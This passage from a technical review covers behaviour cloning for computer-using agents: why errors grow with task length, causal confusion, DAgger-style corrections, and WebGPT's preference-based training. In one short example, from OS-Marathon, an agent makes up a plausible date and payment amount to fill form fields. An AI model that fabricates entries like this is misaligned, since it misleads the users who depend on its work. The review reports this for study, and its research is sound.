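| Scoring | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed maximum for the whole task | No growth with horizon | In proportion to $T$ |
| Up to 1 point for every step | In proportion to $T$ | In proportion to $T^2$ |

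Most tests of computer-using agents belong in the top left cell, because a script gives one score at the end. In these tasks, a long horizon does not by itself make cloning fail.

Experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Foster and colleagues trained policies to copy an agent in a walking simulator and another in the Atari game *Beamrider*, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps. Longer horizons did not increase the loss, and in *Beamrider* they slightly reduced it. But when a small language model had to close sequences of brackets in the right order, the loss rose with length, apparently because longer sequences needed a more complex policy. Long computer tasks seem more like the bracket task than the walking task. A long expense claim involves more than repeating a short task, so the policy has more to learn as well as more steps to take.

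The demonstrators in these experiments were neural networks, and the copies had the same architecture, so a perfect copy was always possible. People are harder to copy because their actions vary, and a separate theoretical bound covers this case. For a task with one final score, the horizon still has no effect, but in the worst case the loss shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. When every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the horizon.

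This penalty depends on how much the variation affects the chance of success. It arises when, for example, some demonstrators guess at an amount and others look it up. If half the demonstrators reopen a closed tab with a keyboard shortcut and half use the history menu, and both routes work equally well, the variation adds nothing to the slow term in the bound.

People also act on information that the model does not have. A demonstrator may remember a figure from a page that has since dropped out of the agent's stored screenshots, and the model then cannot reliably copy the next step, whatever its parameters. If even the best available policy disagrees with the demonstrator on 0.1% of steps, the guarantee for cloning that minimises the number of wrong steps weakens by a term proportional to $0.001 \times T$, which is 0.3 of the total reward over 300 steps. The version with logarithms avoids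 this growth only if the best available policy meets the stricter condition of being close to the demonstrator over whole runs. Foster and colleagues expect cloning to be unstable in practice and consider current theory too coarse to explain why.

### The worst cases

A bound on one method's loss leaves open whether a cleverer method could do better. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that sometimes none can. For any method that learns from $N$ demonstrations, there is a task with $|S|$ distinct situations on which the loss is at least of the order of:

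$$\frac{|S|\,T^2}{N}$$

This limit holds even if the learner can ask the demonstrator what to do while it is acting, as in interactive methods such as DAgger. In a situation it never met during training, the learner knows neither what the demonstrator would do nor where each action leads. Rajaraman and colleagues built tasks in which a wrong guess in such a situation ruins the rest of the run. Plain cloning achieves the same rate when the demonstrator is consistent, so in the worst case it is as good as any alternative.

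The proof allows the right action in a situation to depend on the step number in any way, so what the learner learns at step 5 does not help it at step 6. This case is the bottom right cell of the table above, so the result does not contradict Foster and colleagues. Their own lower bound applies to policies with shared parameters. Under this bound, when every step carries a reward, the loss must sometimes grow in proportion to $T$, even if mistakes are easy to repair and there are only two possible policies.

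Neither worst case can be used to predict how fast a web agent's errors will grow. Exact screens hardly ever repeat, since dates and messages change, so $|S|$ is practically unlimited and a model has to generalise between similar pages. The lower bound is more useful for identifying what the learner is missing, which is knowledge of how every action changes the situation. A learner that already has this knowledge can keep error growth to $T^{3/2}$ when the demonstrator is consistent. For a computer-using agent, the nearest equivalent would be a copy of the website where it could try out actions.

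### Do clicks make errors grow exponentially?

Errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous quantities, such as the angle of a steering wheel. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error during a run can then be exponentially larger than the error in the situations the demonstrator encountered. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a factor of at least $C^T$, up to a constant, where $T$ is the number of steps and $C$ is some number above 1. If $C$ were 1.1, $C^T$ would be about 6.7 after 20 steps and 45 after 40.

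Small copying errors can grow even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves. The proof uses two systems, each with its own demonstrator, and a learner with too little data to tell which system it is in. The corrections that stabilise one system destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but would copy either demonstrator badly. The learner therefore either copies badly or makes one of the systems unstable, and small errors grow in that system.

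The result applies to learners that see only demonstrations and whose policies are smooth, meaning that a small change in the state changes the action only slightly. The policies must also choose actions from the current state alone, with any randomness the same in every state. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid the bound, as can plain cloning if the demonstrations cover a wide enough area around the usual path. When the system itself is unstable, though, changing the policy or the algorithm is not enough in the worst case.

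Many agents, including OpenCUA's, write the coordinates of a click as text, which makes each click a choice from a finite list rather than a continuous action. Simchowitz and colleagues contrast their result with this kind of problem, where known bounds grow at most polynomially with the horizon. Their theorem also does not cover agents that read their own history, since these agents do not decide from the current screen alone.

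Buttons also absorb small errors. On a button 80 pixels wide, a click 5 pixels off centre has the same effect as a perfect one, so the error doesn't carry over to the next screen. A click 50 pixels off misses the button and may immediately open another page. The proof, however, relies on small errors growing gradually.

So the theorem gives little reason to expect exponential growth in ordinary clicking, although it doesn't rule it out. It is more relevant to drawing a line in an image editor or dragging an object in a 3D program, where the result depends on exact positions. Buttons tolerate small errors in position, but OpenCUA-32B found the right location only about half the time in professional software, so many of its misses were too large for that tolerance to help.

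### Copying the wrong cue

Extra information can make a cloned policy worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light is on during most of the braking in the recordings, so a model that sees the dashboard can predict the driver's actions well by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. A model that cannot see the dashboard has to rely on its view of the road, and it drives better.

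Held-out recordings do not expose the fault, because the light and the brake also occur together there. This correlation breaks only when the model is driving. Causal confusion is therefore one way covariate shift harms performance, and the first situation unfamiliar to the model may look ordinary to a person.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on three Atari games and two simulated control tasks by adding the previous action to the model's input. In the games, this action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. Models with this cue needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as models without it, or never caught up. In *Pong*, the cue improved prediction on held-out recordings but lowered the score in play.

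In an experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, one driving model saw the car's past positions and another did not. The model with the history predicted the recorded driving better. But when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other model did and needed 2.9 interventions on average, against 1.3. It also had about twice as many collisions, although the numbers varied widely.

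The cursor position, which OpenCUA kept out of its training frames, was the same kind of cue as the brake light. Computer-using agents are also nearly always given their past actions, which are harder to remove because the agents need them to know what they have already done. People often scroll several times in a row, so a model that ignores the page can often match the recordings by scrolling again after a scroll.

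*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the problem in terms of a hidden cause. In the car example, a hazard on the road makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. On a computer, the hidden cause is often the person's intention. A person's click on "Reserve" is evidence that they want the book, and the next steps in the recording complete the reservation. When an agent clicks "Reserve" by mistake, its history looks the same, so the action most like the recordings is to continue with the reservation. The user's instruction to renew the book is still in the input, so a good model can avoid this, but only if it gives the instruction more weight than its own last few actions.

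More recordings of the same kind may not help, because they contain the same misleading cue. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any chosen subset of the available cues. To find the right subset, they either asked an expert about situations where different subsets led to different actions, or ran the network with different subsets and compared the rewards. Both methods need information from outside the original recordings. The feedback stage also supplies rewards from the agent's own runs.

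### How success falls with length in current agents

Agents also do worse on longer tasks in recent tests. In *AppSim-Bench*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 19 agents on 557 tasks in simulated phone apps and grouped the tasks by the number of steps in a human solution. Success fell with each increase in task length for every agent, including three with extra training for operating interfaces.

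| Agent | Up to 5 steps | 6–10 steps | 11 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.9% | 54.3% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.2% | 52.1% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4% | 52.9% | 33.3% |
| MobileAgent-v3.5 | 41.5% | 26.4% | 15.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 30.1% | 22.9% | 6.7% |
| AgentCPM-GUI | 17.0% | 5.7% | 0.0% |

The figures do not fit a constant error rate per step. If the three groups average 4, 8 and 14 steps, and Claude Opus 4.7's failures on the short tasks came from a fixed risk at each step, it would complete about 35% of the middle group and 16% of the longest. It did much better on both. This is probably partly because some tasks are too hard for reasons unrelated to length, as 28.6% were not solved by any agent. Agents may also repair some of their mistakes.

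Success rates fell more steeply in other tests. In *AgentSynth* (2025), a set of generated computer tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini completed 18% of tasks at the easiest of six levels and 4% at the two hardest, while people completed 70% of the hardest tasks. *DocOS* (2026) gave six agents written instructions for each task. Most of them completed nearly all the one-step tasks, but almost none completed tasks of more than four steps. Without the instructions, they often failed the one-step tasks too, so missing knowledge can stop an agent before errors build up.

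*OSWorld 2.0* has the longest tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of its tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models compared completed any task longer than 163 minutes, although there are only 108 tasks and few can be that long. Partial scores stayed high even on the longest workflows. If one mistake ruined everything after it, these scores should have fallen sharply too. The pattern looks more like the milder case in the worked example, where most mistakes cause only a few checks to fail, but a long task has so many checks that something nearly always goes wrong.

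Agents fail some long tasks only because they run out of steps. In *Odysseys* (2026), a test of long web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 44.5% of 200 tasks with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5% with a limit of 200. A test with only the lower limit would have counted the additional tasks as failures, even though the agent was still on course to complete them. More steps do not prevent every failure, however. When asked to plan a birthday weekend in New York, the agent spent 140 steps comparing hotel prices and never wrote the summary that the user wanted.

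Agents also often get stuck. About 19% of the runs in AppSim-Bench used all 50 steps. Fewer than one in 200 of those runs succeeded, and in 83% of them the agent took the same action at least three times in a row. Such repetition would be expected from a policy that uses its last action as a cue for the next, because each repetition strengthens the cue. But Feng and colleagues did not test for that cause, and they warn that repeating an action can be correct when the screen is changing.

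*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) also reports that failures tend to start at a few risky moments rather than evenly throughout a run. For two small models, failed runs were 2.5 and 2.8 times as long as successful ones, though harder tasks and runs that continue to the step limit would produce a gap like this anyway. An action may look sensible when the agent takes it and cause trouble only several steps later.

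*OS-Marathon* (2026), which tests repetitive work such as entering many records, has an example of one mistake leading to others. After a planning error, an agent had no source for some of the fields it had to fill in, so it made up a plausible date and payment amount. A later check of the form alone might not have caught the invented entries.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of cloning, since the agents had various kinds of training and longer tasks are usually harder in other ways. They do suggest that the damage from a mistake depends heavily on how soon the agent detects it. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) addresses detection without further training. Its software marks each action as a success or failure and returns a new image of the window after each success. This lets the model deal with an error before building on it, although the model still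 has to be able to correct the error.

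## How can a cloned agent be taught to recover from its own mistakes?

An agent can learn by imitation to correct a mistake only if its training data include the situation after the mistake and a good action to take there. Ordinary demonstrations seldom include these, because people rarely make the mistakes that agents make. The classic remedy is to let the agent make mistakes and then ask an expert what it should do next.

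### How DAgger works

Ross and colleagues named this method DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It proceeds in rounds:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and a first policy learns to copy the demonstrations.
2. The policy attempts the task, and software stores every situation it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action they would have taken.
4. The labelled situations join all the earlier data, and a new policy trains on the whole set.
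5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developers keep the policy that performs best on a separate check.

The library agent opened the catalogue page by mistake and then clicked "Reserve". The expert labels the catalogue page with the action "go back" and the next page with "cancel the reservation". The agent's clicks remain in its history, but it is not trained to copy them. It may reach the catalogue page again in the next round, but by then it has been trained on what to do there.

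DAgger's guarantee depends on recoverability, the number $u$ from the previous section, which measures how much one wrong action can cost an expert who then takes over. For a task of $T$ steps, Ross and colleagues proved that at least one policy in the series satisfies:

$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; u\,T\,\epsilon_N + \text{a constant}$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate any single policy could achieve across the situations from all $N$ rounds, and $N$ must grow roughly in proportion to $uT$. If $u$ stays small, the cost grows linearly with the length of the task rather than quadratically.

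The proof depends on training each new policy on the data from all rounds so far, which keeps the policies' average error over many rounds close to that of the best single policy. Since each round tests a policy on situations it reached itself, at least one policy must do well in the situations it reaches. The argument requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have, so the guarantee does not strictly cover language models.

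Recoverability is also a harsh measure for computer tasks because $u$ is a maximum over every situation the agent reaches. If a task ends with a score of 0 or 1, $u$ is the largest drop in the expert's chance of success that any one action can cause. A single irreversible action, such as a payment to the wrong account, is therefore enough to bring $u$ close to 1, even if every other mistake is easy to undo.

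Foster and colleagues showed that DAgger's theoretical advantage is smaller than it had seemed. Ignoring constants, they bound the loss from cloning by $\log|\Pi|/n$ for a task with one final score, and the loss from DAgger by $uT\log|\Pi|/n$. DAgger's bound is lower only if $u$ is below $1/T$, which is 2.5% for a 40-step task. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the set of possible policies, asking the expert during training cannot improve on cloning, even when mistakes are easy to repair. Their analysis assumes that the model can represent the expert exactly, and much of DAgger's practical value may come from cases where it can't.

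### What the extra labels add

One of the first experiments with DAgger used a racing game. A person steered a kart around a track floating in space, and a simple linear controller learned to steer from images of 25 by 19 pixels. With plain cloning, more laps from the expert did not reduce falls, because most laps were alike and did not show how to recover from the controller's mistakes. DAgger added about 1,000 labelled images per round. The kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

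In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned Mario often ended up pressed against obstacles, and the demonstrations contained no example of getting free. DAgger collected such examples and did much better. Mario's average distance rose slightly further, from 2,980 to 3,030 on stages about 4,250 long, when the expert controlled half the steps in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on. Ross and colleagues suggest that, without this help, the early data contained too many examples of Mario stuck in one place. A computer-using agent that repeats a useless click until it runs out of steps would likewise fill its data with examples of being stuck.

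DAgger also gives the agent more data, which alone could explain the improvement. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), a robotics paper, separates the effect of extra data from the effect of corrections. A cloned policy trained on 26,373 labels succeeded 66.7% of the time. With 111,555 labels, all from runs that the teacher controlled, it reached 78.8%. DAgger reached 90.7% with the same number of labels. Most of its gain came in the first round, which raised success to 87.1%. The second and third rounds added about two points each, and the confidence intervals for both gains included zero. If computer tasks behave similarly, one round of corrections may provide most of the benefit.

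### Why repeated labelling is expensive

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) lists three drawbacks of DAgger for robots: people find the labelling tedious, the robot may enter dangerous situations, and each round requires retraining.

All three problems apply to computer use. A person recording a task already knows what they have done and what they want to do next. A person labelling an agent's run has to work out what the agent has done, choose an action for each screen, and then watch the agent do something else. The agent also has to carry out its mistakes, so it needs test accounts or a copy of the website unless someone accepts real errors, such as sending the wrong email. Retraining a large model after every round is slow and expensive.

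Ordinary recording takes less human time than repeatedly labelling an agent's runs. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025), two annotators produced 312 recordings in one day, at about three minutes each. If labelling 312 agent runs per round took as long, the 15 rounds of the kart experiment would take the same two people three working weeks, plus the time for retraining. Recordings can also train any number of later models, whereas labels for one agent's mistakes become less useful once the agent stops making those mistakes.

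Later variants of DAgger need less help from the expert. *When and What to Teach* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes several of them. SafeDAgger queries the expert only when it predicts that the agent will deviate, ThriftyDAgger keeps interventions within a fixed limit, and HG-DAgger lets a person decide when to step in. Replacing the person with a stronger model also reduces human effort.

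### Letting a stronger model finish the task

The two most detailed recent experiments on language-model agents both test software repair, in which an agent reads files, edits code and runs commands to fix a bug. Both use a model as the expert instead of a person, and the agent works without clicking anything on a screen, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents that copy people using a browser.

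Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, first measured how far a cloned student drifts from its expert. They ran each model 50 times on ten problems and converted the history at every turn into a list of 4,096 numbers. They then compared the student's histories with the expert's using the Fréchet distance, which grows as the centres and spreads of two sets of points differ more. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly. Part of this rise may be harmless, because two agents can solve a problem by different routes and each history includes all earlier turns. Still, students trained on this expert's runs ended up in noticeably different situations from the expert.

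Lauffer and colleagues created corrections by letting the student start the task and switching to the expert at a random turn between 0 and 30. They reformatted the student's history for the expert and gave no hint that another model had written it. In one example, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns. The expert then found it and wrote and tested a patch.

The expert continued to the end, and programmed tests checked the result. Lauffer and colleagues discarded every run that failed, ended before the switch to the expert, or contained an obvious loop, such as the same action three times in a row. They then trained the student only on the expert's part of each remaining run, with the student's earlier steps as context.

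The two students had 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems, the corrections produced relative gains over plain cloning of 14% for the smaller student and 13% for the larger one. The larger student solved 23 more problems, a gain of 4.6 percentage points. The table gives the larger student's results with different training data.

| Additional training for the 32-billion-parameter student | Problems solved |
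|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 complete expert runs | 34.4% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 complete expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 complete expert runs | 40.0% |
| With corrections, but without removing loops | 36.4% |
| With corrections, but also copying the student's own steps | 31.8% |

A mixture of corrections and complete expert runs worked best. Corrections start from situations the student has reached, so they contain fewer examples of beginning a task well.

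Copying the student's steps removed nearly all the benefit for the larger student, even though every run in the data had passed its tests. Lauffer and colleagues also trained both students on runs they had completed successfully by themselves. The larger student became much worse, and the smaller one improved little, if at all. A successful run can include pointless or repeated steps, and copying the whole run reinforces them. Loops affected 3.6% of the larger student's corrections, yet removing them raised its score by 3.6 points.

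The timing of the switch mattered less. In smaller experiments with equal amounts of data, switching at turns 0–6 gave 31.0%, turns 7–15 gave 32.4%, and turns 16–30 gave 32.6%. The earliest and latest groups differ by eight problems, which could easily be chance.

The method lacks DAgger's theoretical guarantee, because only the first part of each run comes from the student. The student also never trains on the worst mistakes, because a run that the expert cannot rescue fails its tests and is left out. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that human experts could provide the corrections instead, but did not try this.

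### Mixing teacher and student turn by turn

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original method. At each turn, their method randomly picks either the teacher's or the student's action to carry out, and it picks the teacher's less often as training continues. The teacher also gives its preferred action at every turn, even when the student's is carried out, and the student is trained on all of these actions. The teacher's actions keep early runs from going hopelessly wrong, and later in training most of the situations result from the student's own actions.

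They also tested a version in which the student starts and the teacher finishes, with the student's part growing longer over time. This resembles Lauffer and colleagues' method, except that the teacher also labels the student's turns.

The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. Li and colleagues compared the two methods with cloning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. Cloning trained the student on the teacher's successful runs. Reinforcement learning rewarded the student for passing the tests. In on-policy distillation, the student controlled the whole run and the teacher supplied probabilities for each piece of text the student wrote. The scores cover the 466 problems in SWE-bench Verified that ran on their system.

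| Training | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Turn-by-turn mixing beat the best of the three existing methods by 3.9 points for one student and 3.6 for the other. With 466 problems, chance could account for part of these gaps, but turn-by-turn mixing also came first for both students on 100 separate problems. The reinforcement-learning result is only weak evidence against reinforcement learning, because it used 293 training problems while the other methods drew on 2,338.

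Mixing also made training steadier. After about 3,000 training samples, the smaller student solved 20% of a 100-problem subset with mixing, compared with 13% for on-policy distillation, where a weak student controls every run from the start. With more data, turn-by-turn mixing reached 26%, while cloning peaked at 20% and finished at 19%. The drop from 20% to 19% is only one problem, so the main difference is that cloning stopped improving.

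A more direct measurement supports the same explanation. Li and colleagues let the smaller student attempt 100 tasks and compared its probabilities with the teacher's in the situations it reached. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. Under cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. Under both mixing methods, it stayed near 0.10. Further training on the teacher's situations had therefore made the cloned student match the teacher slightly less closely in the situations the student itself reached.

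This approach is practical because the teacher is a model that can respond at every turn of every run, work that a person would have to do by hand.

### Putting mistakes into the recordings

A less laborious option is to make the expert recover from mistakes during the original recording. Laskey and colleagues added small random disturbances to the expert's controls, so the expert had to keep correcting them. Their method, DART, adjusts the size of the disturbances to match the errors that the trained robot is likely to make. The expert controls the robot throughout and does not have to label runs afterwards.

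Four people used DART to teach a robot to reach an object in a cluttered space, and the robot performed 62% better on average than with plain cloning. In a simulated walking task, DART's disturbances reduced the expert's total reward by only 5% during training, whereas the policies that DAgger ran earned 80% less than the expert. Laskey and colleagues note that disturbances bring no improvement if the robot can represent the expert's behaviour perfectly and has enough data. Their theory also assumes that disturbances don't change how the expert behaves, but they may change how people behave.

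Software that records demonstrations of computer tasks could occasionally open the wrong page and let the annotator find the way back. Inserting wrong actions that a cloned agent had actually taken would be better than inserting random clicks. Many random clicks would land on empty space, while agents tend to make plausible mistakes, such as choosing "Reserve" instead of "Renew". The software would have to run on test accounts.

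The OpenCUA recordings in which Wang and colleagues kept the annotators' errors also show them recovering, but only from the kinds of mistake that people make. An agent that makes other kinds of mistake, such as misjudging the position of a button, will need other examples.

Software can also generate simple corrections by itself. *Advancing Mobile GUI Agents* (2025) describes a phone agent called V-Droid. Its developers took situations that follow a wrong action and labelled each with an action that reverses it, such as "navigate back". Any task has more wrong situations than right ones, so they used a random sample, which made up about 2.5% of the training set. The method suits mistakes that one action can undo, but it helps little when the agent discovers a mistake ten steps later or has already sent an email.

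### Human corrections for phone and desktop agents

Companies have begun to collect corrections from people who supervise real agents. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system in which annotators work through tasks on a virtual computer. At each step, the latest model proposes actions with its reasoning, and the annotator accepts one or provides a better action and thought. ByteDance regularly updates the model and the tasks so that annotators keep working on the model's current weaknesses. It considers this more efficient than correcting failed runs afterwards.

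The resulting data is only partly on-policy, though ByteDance calls it strictly on-policy. When an annotator rejects a bad click, the click never happens, and the next screen follows from the annotator's choice. The agent can learn to avoid the mistake but gets less practice at recovering from one.

*Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes two methods for collecting training data from a phone agent's own mistakes. In one, annotators replay a failed run, find the first important error, and supply the correct action and a short reason. They ignore later errors because most of these follow from the first, which saves a great deal of labelling. In the other, a stronger model scores each step while the agent works. After several low scores in a row, the stronger model takes over for a limited number of steps, returns the task to a workable path and hands back control. The resulting data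 include the bad steps, an explanation of what went wrong, and the recovery.

The finished Xiaomi agent completed 72.0% of the tasks in the company's own test on real phones. That score also reflects two stages of reinforcement learning and a large amount of other data, so it does not show how much the corrections contributed. The same is true of UI-TARS-2's scores.

Ordinary users correct agents too. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people completing 400 web tasks with an agent they could pause or override. The standard tasks took an average of 8.7 steps, of which people performed 1.6 themselves. Some stepped in briefly and returned control, while others waited until late in the task and finished it themselves.

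These recordings resemble the corrections in the software experiments, but they would be harder to use for training. People intervened when the agent made an error or got stuck, and also when they realised they had a preference they hadn't mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste. An agent that copied every intervention would learn some users' preferences as if they were corrections of errors. Guo and colleagues used the data to train models that predict when a user will want to intervene, but did not train an agent to copy the corrections. In a user study, people rated agents that could predict interventions 36.8% more useful.

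### Where imitation ends and feedback begins

These methods differ in whether the agent learns from judgements of its work. If the expert only supplies actions to copy, the method is still imitation, even when the agent's own actions led to the situations.

| Method | What the agent copies | Judgement of the agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Expert's actions | None |
| Disturbances during recording | Expert's actions | None |
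| Turn-by-turn mixing | Teacher's actions | None |
| On-policy expert corrections | Expert's actions | Tests remove failed runs |
| Xiaomi's takeover | Teacher's actions | Low scores trigger the takeover |
| UI-TARS-2 annotation | Actions the annotator accepts or writes | Annotator accepts or rejects each proposal |

DAgger, recording with disturbances and turn-by-turn mixing are forms of imitation. On-policy expert corrections add a feedback filter to imitation, and in Xiaomi's takeover method, feedback determines when a demonstration is given. UI-TARS-2 relies more on feedback, because the agent proposes its own actions and they enter the training data only if a person approves them. All of these methods still use ordinary cloning for the training step.

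An agent that only copies gets no feedback on which of its own habits to drop. Zhang and colleagues tested the value of such feedback on 125 short web tasks. A small student model attempted each task once. When it failed, GPT-4o attempted the same task from the beginning, and if GPT-4o succeeded, the student trained on that attempt.

The untrained student completed 30 tasks, and it completed 29 after cloning GPT-4o's successful runs. Training on pairs, which makes GPT-4o's successful run more probable relative to the student's failed one, raised the total to between 37.5 and 44.5 on average, depending on the formula. GPT-4o itself completed only 84, so many requests for help were wasted. Predicting from similar past tasks whether GPT-4o would succeed reduced requests in the better version from 76.5 to 55.5, but also reduced completed tasks by 2.5.

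The comparison favours feedback over plain cloning, but it does not test DAgger. GPT-4o always started from a fresh page, so its demonstrations never showed how to continue from the page where the student had gone wrong.

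## How does optimisation for human preferences build on a cloned policy?

Correcting an agent's actions requires someone who knows the right action at each step. Comparing two finished results is easier, because people can often tell which answer is better even if they couldn't have written either. WebGPT is the defining example of an agent that learned first from demonstrations and then from such comparisons. The system, built on GPT-3, is no longer current, but *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes each stage in enough detail to separate what cloning contributed from what feedback added.

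OpenAI used the cloned policy in three ways. It produced answers for people to compare. A copy of it became the reward model, which learned to predict those comparisons. Reinforcement learning then started from the cloned policy, with a penalty for moving away from it.

### A browser made of text

Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Nakano and colleagues published one of the text summaries of the browser that the model received. The question is how to train the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts, and the summary contains one quoted passage about crows, a list of past actions (a search, a click, a quote and a return to the results), the visible part of the results page and the number of actions left, 96. The model had to reply with one of these commands:

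| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Bing and shows the results |
| Click | Opens a link |
| Find in page | Scrolls to the next occurrence of a phrase |
| Quote | Saves a passage as a reference |
| Scroll, Top, Back | Moves around the page or returns to the previous one |
| End | Stops browsing, with or without going on to an answer |

Any other text had no effect but still used up an action. The model's only memory between steps was the summary. When the model stopped browsing, it received the question and the passages it had saved, then wrote an answer with references.

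GPT-3 could already read and summarise, but it couldn't write browser commands in the required format. Contractors therefore recorded 6,209 demonstrations of the task, each taking about 15 minutes. They used a graphical version of the browser that gave them nearly the same information and actions as the model. Cloning these demonstrations was enough to make browsing useful. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a version of GPT-3 trained to give short answers got 58.7% right by itself and 69.5% when it also received the cloned model's output.

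Contractors also made 21,548 comparisons between two answers to the same question, each taking about ten minutes. They judged how far the references supported each claim and decided which answer was more useful overall, without having to research the question themselves. Training used only the final verdict that one answer was better or that the two were equal. The answers came from models of several sizes, trained in several ways, but most came from models of the largest size, with 175 billion parameters.

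OpenAI trained the final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation. It also used separate questions for cloning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Otherwise, the policy could have entered reinforcement learning with memorised answers, and the reward model could have scored answers to questions it had trained on.

A small group of 56 contractors supplied the demonstrations and comparisons, and five of them produced about half the data. When two contractors judged the same pair, they agreed about 73% of the time. A tie from one and a definite choice from the other counted as half an agreement.

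### Turning comparisons into a score

To make the reward model, OpenAI took the cloned model and removed its last layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next piece of text. In its place, the network learned to output a single number for a question and an answer with references. The difference between two answers' scores gives the probability that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$:

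$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle. Conversely, a preference rate of $p$ corresponds to a lead of $\log(p/(1-p))$ points, known as the log-odds.

Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, it reduces this loss:

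$$-\left[\,y\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)+(1-y)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)\,\right]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the contractor preferred $A$, 0 if they preferred $B$, and 0.5 for a tie. Suppose the contractor preferred $A$. If $A$ scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If $B$ scores one point higher, the loss is 1.31, and training raises $A$'s score relative to $B$'s. For a tie, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

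Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling its parameters added about 0.4. Since contractors often disagreed with each other, no reward model could have predicted every choice correctly.

### Keeping reinforcement learning near the clone

In the reinforcement-learning stage, the policy started as an exact copy of the clone. It browsed, wrote an answer and received the reward model's score at the end of the run. OpenAI updated it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The reward for a run with question $q$ and answer $a$ was:

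$$R=r(q,a)-\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(w_t\mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{clone}}(w_t\mid c_t)}$$

In the second term, $w_t$ is each piece of text the policy wrote, whether a command or part of the answer, and $c_t$ is its input at that moment. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and was 0.02 in WebGPT. If the clone gave a word a probability of 0.2 and the new policy gives it 0.4, the logarithm is 0.69 and the reward falls by 0.014. A word that has become less probable raises the reward slightly. But the sum of the logarithms can't be negative when averaged over the policy's own runs. This average is the KL divergence, which Li and colleagues used to compare a student with its teacher.

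The penalty came from earlier work at OpenAI. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts and gave two reasons for using it. It discourages the policy from settling on a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. A reward model may give a strange answer a high score because no contractor judged anything like it.

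Stiennon and colleagues tested this danger by training policies with different penalties. People liked the summaries more after light optimisation. With heavier optimisation, the reward model predicted further improvement, but people's preference for the summaries fell.

There is an exact formula for the policy that maximises the average reward after the penalty. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give it as:

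$$\pi^*(a\mid q)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{clone}}(a\mid q)\,e^{\,r(q,a)/\beta}$$

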